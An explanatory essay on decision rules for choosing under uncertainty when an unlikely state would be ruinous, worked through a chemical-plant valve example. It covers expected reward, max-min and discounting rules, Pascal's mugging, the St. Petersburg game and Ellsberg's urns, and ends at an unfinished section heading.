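# Decision Rules That Guard Against Unlikely Catastrophes

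## Choosing an action when an unlikely state would be ruinous

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, firm, government or machine) should choose when the results of its actions depend on facts it does not know. The agent usually knows enough to call some possibilities likely and others remote, but it has to act before it can learn more. The problem is hard when one of the remote possibilities would be ruinous. For example, a mountaineer may have a good forecast but face a small chance of a storm on the summit, or a regulator may have to decide whether to license a chemical that is almost certainly harmless.

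Under the standard theory, the agent multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing means to given ends. More cautious rules tell the agent to plan for the worst possible outcome, to plan for the worst outcome that is likely enough to take seriously, or to seek a high average while limiting how bad the bad outcomes may be. The choice of rule hardly matters for many everyday decisions, but when one possible outcome is ruinous, people who agree on every fact can choose opposite actions because they follow different rules.

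### States, actions and rewards

The usual way to write down such a problem comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, Savage separated what an agent is unsure of from what it cares about. The agent is unsure of the *state*, which it doesn't control. Each state is one complete way the world might be, as far as the decision goes. The agent cares about the result, which depends on both the state and the action. The *reward* u(a,s) is a number that measures how good the result of action a is in state s.

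Suppose a manager has to finish a batch in a chemical plant whose pressure-relief valve may have a fault. In the benign state, the valve is sound. In the faulty state, it sticks, and running at full pressure will spoil part of the batch. In the ruinous state, it has seized, and running at full pressure will burst the vessel. The manager can run the plant at full pressure (Fast), run it at reduced pressure (Careful), or shut it down and wait for a new valve (Stop).

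| Action | Benign (probability 0.90) | Faulty (0.09) | Ruinous (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 40 | −3,000 |
| Careful | 60 | 50 | −200 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The valve's condition is fixed before anyone chooses how to run the plant. Running the plant hard exposes a seized valve but does not cause it to seize, so each state has the same probability in every row of the table. Much of the standard theory depends on setting up the table this way.

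The rewards, including the −3,000, are not sums of money. One common method sets such numbers through gambles. If the best result in the table counts as 100 and the worst as −3,000, then giving Stop a 10 means that the manager is indifferent between stopping for sure and a gamble with a 97.1% chance of the best result and a 2.9% chance of the burst vessel. The sizes of the gaps between rewards are therefore meaningful, and averaging uses them. A rule that considers only worst cases needs just a ranking of the results from best to worst.

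### From evidence to a posterior

Suppose the manager reached the probabilities in the table in two steps. She started with records of old valves of this type, which gave a starting point, or *prior*, of 0.80 for benign, 0.16 for faulty and 0.04 for ruinous. An inspector then passed the valve. Inspectors pass 90% of sound valves, 45% of sticking ones and 20% of seized ones.

Imagine 1,000 such plants. In 800 the valve is sound, and the inspector passes 720 of them. In 160 it sticks, and 72 pass. In 40 it has seized, and 8 pass. That makes 800 passes in all, of which 90% are benign, 9% faulty and 1% ruinous. These are the figures in the table. They make up the *posterior*, the probabilities the agent gives to the states after taking the evidence into account. The general recipe is Bayes' rule:

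p(s|o) = p(s) × p(o|s) / p(o)

Here o is the observation (the pass), p(s) is the prior probability of state s, p(o|s) is the probability of o if s is the true state, and p(o) is the overall probability of o, which is 0.80 in this case. Simeone (2026) shows in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that an agent who wants the highest average reward can discard the observation once it has the posterior, since nothing else in the observation could improve its choice.

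Had the inspector failed the valve, the same arithmetic would have given probabilities of 0.40, 0.44 and 0.16. The ruinous state would have become four times as probable as before the inspection but would still have been the least likely of the three. People often confuse how much the evidence has changed a probability with how high the probability now is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Examples, Tables, and Proof Sketches* gives the example of a drug test taken by a member of a population in which 3% use heroin. The test catches 95% of users and clears 90% of non-users, yet a positive result raises the probability of use only to 22.7%, so treating that result as near proof would commit the fallacy.

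### Three rules, three choices

If one action does at least as well as another in every state and better in some, it *dominates* the other, and the agent can rule out the worse one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that decision theorists agree on this, and says the difficulty lies in choosing among the actions that remain. Here all three remain, because Fast is best if the valve is sound, Careful if it sticks, and Stop if it has seized.

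The *expected-reward rule* is to choose the action with the highest probability-weighted average reward. For Fast, the average is 0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 40 − 0.01 × 3,000 = 63.6. The average is 56.5 for Careful and 10 for Stop, so the manager runs the plant Fast.

Under the *max-min rule*, the manager chooses the action whose worst result is best, counting every state considered possible. The worst results are −3,000 for Fast, −200 for Careful and 10 for Stop, so the manager stops. The rule uses probabilities only to separate possible states from impossible ones. The size of the disaster does not affect the choice either, since the manager would still stop if the worst result for Fast were −300 or −3 million.

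The *restricted max-min rule* considers only sufficiently probable states and chooses the action whose worst result among them is best. Suppose the manager sets aside any state with a probability below 0.05. The *retained set* then contains the benign and faulty states. The worst results in this set are 40 for Fast, 50 for Careful and 10 for Stop, so the manager chooses Careful.

The same table and posterior therefore yield three different actions. The 0.05 cut-off is a *prudence parameter*, a number that sets how cautious the rule is, and changing it can change the action. If the cut-off is 0.01 or lower, all three states stay in and the restricted rule leads to Stop. At 0.10, only the benign state is left and the rule leads to Fast.

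The expected-reward rule has no such adjustable parameter, but its choice in this case is also easy to change. If the probability of ruin rises from 1% to a little over 1.25%, with the benign and faulty states still in a ratio of ten to one, Careful has the higher average reward. The same happens if the probabilities stay as they are but the reward for a burst vessel falls from −3,000 to below −3,710. An error of about a quarter in either number is enough to change the choice, and few people could estimate either that accurately.

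*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* lists minimax regret among the other prominent rules. Regret is the shortfall from the best action in the state that turns out to be true, and the agent chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regrets here are 3,010 for Fast, 210 for Careful and 90 for Stop, so the agent chooses Stop, as it would under max-min.

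### Known chances, rival hypotheses and an incomplete list

A probability of 0.01 can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty within a model, uncertainty across models, and uncertainty about whether the models are adequate. A model here is a hypothesis about how the world works that predicts observations and the results of actions.

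Sometimes the agent knows the odds. If the maker has opened many thousands of valves with this history and found that one in a hundred had seized, the manager knows how likely it is that this valve has seized, but not whether it has. Economists reserve the word "risk" for this case.

More often there are rival hypotheses. Suppose two engineers disagree about how the valve corrodes. On one account the probability that it has seized is 0.5%, on the other 3%, and the manager gives the accounts weights of 80% and 20%. The average is again 1%, so the table is unchanged, but the better action depends on which account is right. Under the expected-reward rule, a manager who knew the first was right would run Fast, and one who knew the second was right would run Careful, because at 3% the average reward for Fast falls to about 2 while Careful still earns about 51. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity,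 and misspecification*, also separate doubt about the weights (here 80% and 20%) from doubt about what each account predicts.

The deepest doubt is whether the true hypothesis is on the list. Formal treatments have often assumed that it is. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) trace this assumption to the statistician Abraham Wald and call it "often questionable". Bayes' rule alone doesn't help, because it divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses and leaves none for any others. Ghirri and colleagues point out that if every hypothesis on the list may be false, a probability of 80% for one of them can hardly be the agent's belief that it is true. They suggest reading it as the belief that this hypothesis comes closest to the truth.

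If the list of states is incomplete, the cautious choice can be dangerous as well as the bold one. Stop earns 10 in each listed state. Simeone describes safe actions of this kind, whose reward is guaranteed in any state compatible with the observation, but the guarantee covers only the states that someone thought of. If the vessel's contents become unstable when they cool, and nobody listed that state, shutting down could be the manager's most dangerous option.

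Accounting for the possibility that the list is false or incomplete can change a decision. Ghirri and colleagues applied a rule that does this to climate policy, and it favoured stricter carbon budgets and less temporary overshoot of the target.

In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson sorts these cases by how much the agent knows about the probability of a catastrophe. Stefánsson starts with asteroid strikes, whose probability astronomers can calculate with good confidence. For a climate catastrophe, an agent may know only that the probability is at least as high as that of some familiar event, such as drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of ten. According to Stefánsson, experts can do little more than guess at the probability of human extinction through artificial intelligence. Finally, an agent may suspect that there are dangers it has not thought of, and Stefánsson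 finds no consensus on how such an agent should choose.

### What makes a loss catastrophic

The word "catastrophe" is hard to define. A regional governor used it for the train accident at Kaprun, which killed 155 people, but few would use it for the 552 deaths on Austria's roads in 2010. Stefánsson reviews several attempts to explain the difference. Martin Peterson counts any outcome at or below a certain point on the scale of rewards as a catastrophe, so whether the road deaths qualify depends on whether a year of them is treated as one outcome or as hundreds. Ralph Keeney holds that if two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one that concentrates them is more catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death. Applying this definition requires exact probabilities, which are missing for many of the dangers that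 people most readily call catastrophic. Richard Posner defines a catastrophe as a harm so great and sudden that it seems cut off from the events before it.

For comparing decision rules, a loss counts as catastrophic if it is so large that one improbable state can dominate the average, or if nothing the agent does later can undo it. The burst vessel meets the first condition. At a probability of 1%, it lowers Fast's average from 93.6 to 63.6, and at just over 3% it would cancel out everything Fast earns in the other two states. If people die in the explosion, it meets the second condition too.

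The branches don't always apply together, since a company may earn back an enormous fine over the years, while the loss of a small local species is permanent. They also call for different precautions. Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later, and that the possibility of catastrophe justifies special precautions against the worst case. In the plant example, a manager who stops today keeps the option to run Fast next week with a new valve. If the 10 for Stop leaves out the value of that option, the table understates the value of stopping.

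### What divides the rules

Much of the disagreement is about small probabilities. One question is whether a state with a probability of one in a billion should still be weighted by that probability. If so, a large enough loss in that state can determine the choice of anyone who admits that it is possible. If agents may instead ignore states below some probability, that cut-off needs a justification, and its effect may depend on how finely they divide the states. For example, a cut-off of 0.05 keeps a "faulty" state with a probability of 0.09, but if the agent splits that state into two separate faults of 0.045 each, it removes both.

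Other questions concern the probabilities. Does the manager know enough to average over the valve's states, or only enough to say which states are possible? As evidence comes in, can a run of misleading observations push the true hypothesis out of the retained set shortly before it matters? What should the manager do if the pressure gauge is broken, or if the plant has started using a material that none of the records cover? And who should set the prudence parameter, given that the valve is sound nine times out of ten and each needless stop gives up a reward of 90?

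## The case for averaging over every state, and the dispute over tiny probabilities

Under the expected-reward rule, the manager runs the plant Fast and accepts a 1% chance of bursting the vessel, which can look careless. Defenders of the rule answer that it follows from modest requirements on her preferences, and that the −3,000 she entered in the table already fully accounts for how bad an explosion would be. Their case is strong for ordinary probabilities, but most of the rule's problems arise when probabilities are tiny.

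### The argument for averaging

One argument for averaging is that if an agent faces the same gamble thousands of times, its average result will very probably be close to the probability-weighted average, so choosing the option with the highest average will very probably earn the most. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that this depends on which gambles come up. If the prizes are so improbable that the agent will almost certainly never win one, averaging is almost certain to be the worse policy. The argument also gives a manager little reason to average if her first burst vessel would end her career, since she could not keep repeating the gamble.

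A stronger argument needs no repetition. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks gambles by their average reward, on some scale of rewards, if its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
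- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to an equal chance of Y, when both gambles give the same thing otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

Continuity is the demanding condition where catastrophes are concerned. It implies that some chance of a burst vessel is small enough to accept in order to run at full pressure instead of stopping. Anyone who would refuse even the smallest chance rejects continuity.

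The plant example shows how the proof works. Continuity lets the manager match each result in her table with an equally good gamble between the best result and a burst vessel. She has already matched Stop's 10 with a gamble that has a 2.9% chance of the burst. The 40 for running Fast with a sticking valve corresponds to a 1.9% chance, and the 60 for Careful with a sound valve to 1.3%. Independence lets her replace every result with its matching gamble, so each action becomes a single gamble between the best result and the burst. The chance of the burst is 1.17% for Fast, 1.40% for Careful and 2.90% for Stop. She picks Fast because its chance is the smallest. Ranking actions this way always agrees with ranking them by average reward.

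This is why defenders say that the rewards already account for how bad a catastrophe would be. The manager entered −3,000 to reflect how large a chance of an explosion she would accept rather than stop. If she now wants extra protection because explosions are terrible, she is either counting the explosion twice or should have entered a lower number. The reply is fair, but it assumes that she could judge at the start how much risk of ruin to accept. People often want a more cautious rule because they can't make that judgement.

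Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Savage derived both probabilities and rewards from an agent's preferences, and the plant example follows his layout of states and actions. His best-known condition is the *sure-thing principle*. If the manager would prefer Careful to Fast on learning that the night shift is short of staff, and also on learning that it is full, she should prefer Careful before she knows which is true.

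Some philosophers find such conditions obvious. Others support them with *money pumps*, which are series of trades that guarantee a loss for an agent that breaks the condition. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with its original item and less money. Kosonen notes that money pump arguments exist for all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

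Averaging also makes evidence easy to use. Suppose the manager has to write her instructions before the inspector reports. Her overall average is the sum of the averages for a pass and a fail, each weighted by its probability, so she can pick the best action for each report separately. Simeone's result that she needs only the posterior relies on this step. After a pass, Fast is best at 63.6. After a fail, Careful is best at 14, compared with 10 for Stop and −422.4 for Fast. The plan averages 53.7, compared with 48 for Careful, her best action without an inspection. When the report arrives, she'll have no reason to depart from her plan, and a free inspection can never lower her expected reward.

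### How fragile the verdict is

The manager's choice of Fast depends on the difference between 1% and 1.25%. Compared with Careful, Fast earns 40 more if the valve is sound, 10 less if it sticks and 2,800 less if it has seized. Keep the faulty state at 9%, and let r be the probability of the ruinous state, so that 0.91 − r is left for the benign one. The advantage of Fast is then

40 × (0.91 − r) − 10 × 0.09 − 2,800 × r = 35.5 − 2,840r

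This is zero at the switching point, r = 0.0125.

| Probability of ruin | Average for Fast | Average for Careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 79.1 | 57.8 |
| 1% | 63.6 | 56.5 |
| 1.25% | 55.85 | 55.85 |
| 2% | 32.6 | 53.9 |
| 5% | −60.4 | 46.1 |

Small changes in the assumptions would move the probability that far. The 1% came from a prior of 4% and the assumption that inspectors pass 20% of seized valves. If they pass slightly more than 25%, or if the prior should have been 5%, the manager should run Careful. Only very long records could show whether the true rate is 1% or 1.25%. Among 400 similar valves, she would expect four seized valves at the lower rate and five at the higher. She would need records of about 6,300 valves before the gap between the rates was twice the usual random error.

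In the rule's defense, mistakes near the switching point do little harm. If the probability of ruin is actually 1.5%, the manager who runs Fast gives up only about 7 points on average. The damage is serious if the estimate is wrong by a factor of five or ten, and errors of that size are common when an event is so rare that someone has to judge its probability instead of counting past cases.

Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, explains why such judgements may distort an average even if they are as likely to be too high as too low. It is natural to think of errors about small probabilities as factors, such as ten times too high or ten times too low. Suppose the truth is 1% and an expert is equally likely to say 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The average estimate is 3.7%, because the high estimate is 9 percentage points above the truth and the low one is only 0.9 below it. A manager who puts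 such estimates straight into her table will overstate the danger on average. But she can't simply scale every estimate down, because a surprisingly low one is more likely to be an underestimate, which she should raise.

### Pascal's mugging and the St. Petersburg game

At a probability of 1%, these are problems of measurement, and better data would help. Far smaller probabilities raise a different objection, which philosophers call *fanaticism*. If rewards have no limit, a large enough gain or loss at any probability above zero will determine what an averaging agent does. If the plant also had a one-in-a-billion state in which Fast did more than 7.1 billion points worse than Careful, the manager should run Careful, whatever the other 999,999,999 cases in a billion were like.

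The best-known illustration is Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is one in ten quadrillion. In Russell's retelling, Pascal values a happy day and the wallet at 1 each, so the offer has an expected value of 100 and he hands the wallet over. However small a probability Pascal names, the stranger can promise a prize large enough to make the offer worth taking. A threat works as well as a promise, and in Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier version the mugger threatens to kill an enormous number of people.

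Perhaps Pascal should assign lower probabilities to larger promises. Kosonen reports Peter Baumann's argument that the probabilities should fall faster than the rewards rise, and a related proposal from Robin Hanson. Hanson would reduce the probability of a claim to control the fates of vast numbers of others in proportion to that number, since few people can be in such a position. Kosonen replies that this has less force if the stranger only promises to lengthen Pascal's own life, because it isn't so surprising that Pascal should have great influence over his own future.

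Another reply is that Pascal should allow for his own errors. Russell supposes that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, the other half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. Whichever chance he guesses, he should therefore use the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Suppose each mugger offers a prize worth 1.5 wallets by Pascal's guess. If he guessed the higher chance, the prize is really worth about 0.75 wallets, and he should refuse. If he guessed the lower chance, the mugger had to promise 10,000 times as much, so the offer is really worth more than 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore turn away the muggers who look more honest and pay those who look less honest. Russell also tries more realistic models of error, which change how large the prize has to be, but some finite prize is always large enough.

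The problem goes back to 1713, when Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed what became the St. Petersburg game. In its usual form, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the average (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the average is infinite. Nicolaus observed that nobody sensible would pay even 20 coins to play. His cousin Daniel answered that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, which makes the average value finite. But the puzzle returns if the prize is days of life, or something else whose value doesn't shrink in this way.

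Nicolaus Bernoulli had a simpler solution. In a translation that Kosonen quotes, he wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

### Dropping improbable outcomes

The philosopher Bradley Monton revived this proposal in 2019 and named it *Nicolausian discounting*. In its simplest form, the agent sets a probability cut-off and treats every outcome less likely than that as impossible. The agent then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1, and averages over the remaining outcomes. According to Kosonen, Monton holds that agents ought to do this, while Nicholas Smith holds only that they may.

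Defenders of ignoring tiny probabilities have picked very different cut-offs. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risk of death at 47 and at 37. Monton's figure is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. These cut-offs make the St. Petersburg game worth about $13, $17 and $50, respectively.

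Monton argues mainly that averaging leaves Pascal exposed to the mugger as long as Pascal accepts any chance that the mugger is honest. Since no single cut-off stands out, Monton lets each person choose one within reason. He admits that he has no complete theory.

With any of these cut-offs, the manager would keep the 1% chance of a burst vessel and average as before. Bernoulli wanted to stop improbable prizes from dominating a decision, but dropping improbable states also removes improbable disasters. With the cut-off of 0.05 from the restricted max-min example, the burst is dropped, the averages become 94.5 for Fast, 59.1 for Careful and 10 for Stop, and the manager runs Fast. She would still run Fast if the chance of a burst were 4.9%, even though averaging over every state would then give −57.3 for Fast and 46.4 for Careful. Restricted max-min starts by dropping the same state but then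 chooses Careful.

Dropping improbable *states* is a different rule from dropping improbable *outcomes*. Suppose the vessel could burst for six unrelated reasons, each a separate state with a probability of 0.01. An agent who drops states below 0.05 removes all six and expects no burst. An agent who drops outcomes below 0.05 first adds the six probabilities, gets 0.06, and still takes the burst into account.

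### Objections to dropping

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes the objection that any particular cut-off is arbitrary from the objection that the principles of rational choice shouldn't change abruptly at some probability. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, add that no number seems to exclude exactly the bets people find objectionable. If the cut-off is 0.00001, the agent will still accept a bet with a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize, and that bet is hardly more sensible than the ones it excludes. A deliberately vague cut-off would soften this objection.

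The next problem is that every outcome may be improbable. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large N. The game is clearly worth playing, but the probability of each prize falls below the cut-off, so the agent has nothing left to average. For similar cases, *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes first grouping neighbouring prizes until each group is probable enough to keep. The agent could also drop improbable outcomes only until their total probability reaches the cut-off, but Pruss points out that this requires a rule for which outcomes to drop first.

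Beckstead and Thomas give an answer they call *tail discounting*. For each action, the agent sets aside any reward so low that the chance of doing that badly or worse is below the cut-off, and any reward so high that the chance of doing that well or better is below it. It averages the rest and uses the rewards it set aside only to break ties. This removes the arbitrariness in how the agent describes outcomes, but it doesn't help with unlikely catastrophes, because they are among the low rewards set aside.

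Dropping outcomes can also lead an agent to pass over an action that dominates another. Suppose someone offers the manager a free blast shield that would raise the reward for a burst from −3,000 to −100. With the cut-off at 0.05, Fast scores 94.5 with or without the shield. Monton would add a rule that the agent takes the dominant action when this happens. But if the shield lowers the reward by a hundredth of a point when the valve is sound, it no longer dominates, and the manager declines it.

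Tie-breaking fails in a more surprising way in an example from Kosonen, with a cut-off of 0.03:

| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Ticket B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Ticket B is never worse than A and is better in the second column. The chance of $100 is 1% with A and 2% with B, so the agent drops that prize from both. The rest of A is worth $5.05 and the rest of B is worth $5.00. Raising a prize from $10 to $100 makes the ticket look worse to the agent, because the agent no longer counts that prize.

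Dropping states avoids this result but can make the agent's preferences cyclic. Kosonen considers merging states when each option under comparison pays the same amount in all of them, so that the verdict doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides the states. Suppose the agent drops states with a probability below 0.02, and a number from 1 to 100 is drawn at random. Ticket X pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, ticket Y always pays $10, and ticket Z pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 otherwise. Between X and Y, the agent keeps the 2% state and prefers X, which averages $20. Between Y and Z, it drops the 1% state and prefers Y. Between Z and X, the numbers 1 and 2 give different results, so they count as two states of 1% each. The agent drops both and prefers Z, which completes the cycle. If it instead divides the states for all three tickets at once, it chooses Y, but removing Z makes it switch to X.

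For safety, the most practical objection is that small risks add up. Suppose a company runs 100 plants once a day, each run has a one-in-20,000 chance of an explosion, and every manager ignores that chance because it falls below Buffon's cut-off. The chance of at least one explosion in a year is about 84%. Kosonen gives the example of someone who fires into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person enjoys the excitement and faces a negligible risk, so discounting implies that everyone should welcome the shot, even though the bullet will very probably hit somebody.

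The obvious fix, which Monton favours for similar choices, is to judge them together as one policy. This works when a single company makes all the choices, but when different people make them, what each should do depends on what the others choose. Kosonen describes a set of independent defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid. If there is only one system, its operator should do nothing, but if there are enough that one will probably succeed, every operator should try.

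Discounting also violates the independence condition, so an agent may plan one choice and later make another. Suppose the cut-off is 5% and the manager can choose between a 6% chance of 1,000 and a sure 20. She takes the gamble, whose expected value is 60. Now suppose she will face this choice only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, the gamble offers a 3% chance of 1,000, which she ignores, so she plans to take the 20 and would pay a small fee to commit herself to it. She could have avoided the fee by choosing the 20 after the toss. Kosonen thinks this kind of exploitation may be one of the hardest problems for every version of discounting.

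### Recklessness, timidity or intransitivity

Beckstead and Thomas argue that no attractive rule avoids both fanaticism and blindness to small chances. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on for 50,000 trades.

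| Trades accepted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of happy life | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros |
| Probability | 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 | below 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the prize by ten for a trivial increase in risk, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night.

The general argument uses two definitions. A view is *reckless* if, for any sure prize and any positive probability, however small, some finite prize at that probability is better than the sure prize. A view is *timid* if, however strictly one defines a slight reduction in probability, there is some prize and some slight reduction that no increase in the prize could make up for. If a view isn't timid, then for any sure prize, some larger prize at a slightly lower probability is better, and a still larger prize at a slightly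 lower probability again is better than that. A finite number of these slight reductions leads from certainty down to any positive probability. If the view is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the view is reckless. Every view is therefore timid, reckless or intransitive.

The argument doesn't involve averages, so a different formula won't avoid it. Tail discounting is timid, while the expected-reward rule is reckless if rewards have no upper limit. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets agents give extra weight to an action's worse results, is also reckless in that case, because a tiny chance of a good result still has some weight and a large enough prize will make up for how small that weight is.

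When applied to losses, "reckless" and "timid" nearly swap their ordinary meanings. An agent who is reckless about losses would accept a large, certain loss to remove a tiny chance of a much larger one, which most people would call extreme caution. An agent who is timid about losses will sometimes refuse to make a possible disaster far smaller if that makes it slightly more likely. For example, with tail discounting at a cut-off of 0.05, the manager would rather face a 4.9% chance of a burst vessel than a 5.1% chance of a slightly spoiled batch. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against this kind of timidity.

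Besides the devil's offers, they argue against timidity with a raffle that gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose a redesign makes each win save 10,000 lives, except in one win out of a hundred, when the mechanism fails and saves only 999. The redesign is clearly an improvement. Each further step multiplies the lives saved by ten if the mechanism works and reduces them by one if it fails. After 1,000 steps, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving a number of lives with more than a thousand digits. A view that is timid in this case implies that the final raffle is not better than the first, although every step improved it.

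Reckless views also have troubling implications. For any such view, Beckstead and Thomas construct a variant of the St. Petersburg game that is better, according to that view, than each of its possible outcomes, so an agent would regret the result whatever it was. Given very weak further assumptions, a reckless agent will also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas describe a future society that could build a finite utopia but devotes nearly all its resources to research into infinite rewards, and never stops even as it grows more certain that the research will fail.

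Beckstead and Thomas show that averaging over the views themselves, when unsure which is right, leads back to recklessness. If an agent gives any weight to a theory with unlimited rewards, the agent's combined scale of rewards has no limit either. They suggest that this may be a reason to treat doubt about values differently from doubt about facts.

### Limits on reward, and later replies

The usual way to average over every state without fanaticism is to set upper and lower limits on rewards. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms require this, so textbook theory already has an answer to the mugger. If nothing can be worse than −1 million, a one-in-a-billion state can lower an average by no more than a thousandth of a point. The burst vessel, at −3,000, is well within the limit and still counts in full.

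Limits on reward are least convincing for the largest disasters, because additional harm hardly counts once value is near its lower limit. In one of Kosonen's examples, a coin toss leads either to a large number of unhappy lives or to one person receiving a lollipop. If the unhappy lives already bring value close to the limit, it can count as an improvement to add far more of them in exchange for a second lollipop if the coin falls the other way. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that value has a lower limit, since another year of misery doesn't seem less bad because there have been many others.

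Kosonen also tries to repair discounting. In one version, the agent caps improbable gains and losses instead of removing them. The agent treats an extreme gain as the largest gain it has a non-negligible chance of equalling or exceeding, and handles losses the same way. Tickets A and B then both score $5.10, and the tie-break correctly favours B. But this version also breaks independence, so the agent will still pay for things it could have had free. Capping also offers little protection against ruin. The plant has only a 1% chance of any loss, so with a cut-off of 0.05 and losses measured from zero, the manager would count that loss as zero. Kosonen concludes that the problems undermine discounting as a theory of rational choice.

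Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, similarly argues that any precise procedure a discounter uses to decide which improbable outcomes to ignore leads either to fanatical choices or to circular preferences. Letting the cut-off vary with the context, on this argument, doesn't help.

These results don't show that fanaticism is correct. Kosonen reviews arguments that derive it from principles such as the one that an agent's choices shouldn't depend on events in distant galaxies that it can't affect. In St. Petersburg games, the general form of that principle conflicts with the principle that better chances of better results make a gamble better. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some objections to moderate views apply only to less plausible versions of them, and that fanatics face the other objections too. On this view, people can keep ignoring tiny chances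 of enormous value without much worry. That seems reasonable in cases like Pascal's mugging, but it leaves open how small a chance of disaster has to be before a regulator may ignore it.

Averaging can also fail to give an answer, because some probability distributions put so much weight on extreme outcomes, both good and bad, that the weighted sum does not converge. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence plausibly supports such a distribution for the total value of humanity's future. If so, an agent who cares about that total and follows the expected-reward rule alone can never rank one real action above another.

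## The case for guarding against the worst possible state

An agent who averages needs a probability for every state, and the plant manager's choice depends on whether the chance of a seized valve is above or below 1.25%. If nobody can tell her which, she may want a rule that works without an exact figure. The simplest is the max-min rule, which uses almost no information about probabilities, and she would stop if she followed it. A later version uses whatever she does know about the probabilities and is much easier to defend.

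### Nature as an opponent

Max-min goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published a general theory of acting on data in 1950. In Wald's theory, a plan fixes an action for each observation the agent might make. The agent works out each plan's average result in each state and picks the plan whose worst average is best. If the agent will make no more observations, a plan is just an action, and the agent only has to compare the worst entry in each row of a table like the manager's.

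The rule can be pictured as a game in which the manager picks a row of the table, and then an opponent who wants her to do badly picks the column. If she picked Fast or Careful, the opponent would pick the seized valve, so she picks Stop.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, acknowledge that agents seldom face a real opponent. Agents prepare for the worst because they know only which possibilities are open. Imagining an opponent is still mathematically useful. Under mild conditions, the max-min choice is also the best choice on average under one particular probability distribution, the one the opponent would pick. A max-min agent therefore acts like an averaging agent with pessimistic beliefs. In the plant, this means acting as if the valve were certain to seize, which is far more pessimistic than anything the manager's records support.

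### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which many people seem cautious about probabilities they don't know. In the simplest case, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins.

A second example is harder to reconcile with averaging. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random.

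| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest possible chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because an averaging agent would prefer A to B only if it thought red more likely than black, and D to C only if it thought the reverse. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, and within each pair that payment is the same.

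People who choose A and D know the exact chance of winning with those options, but only a range for B and C. Ellsberg called this kind of uncertainty *ambiguity*. Defenders of averaging treat this pattern of choices as a mistake, but it isn't obviously foolish to count ambiguity against B and C.

### The worst probabilities instead of the worst state

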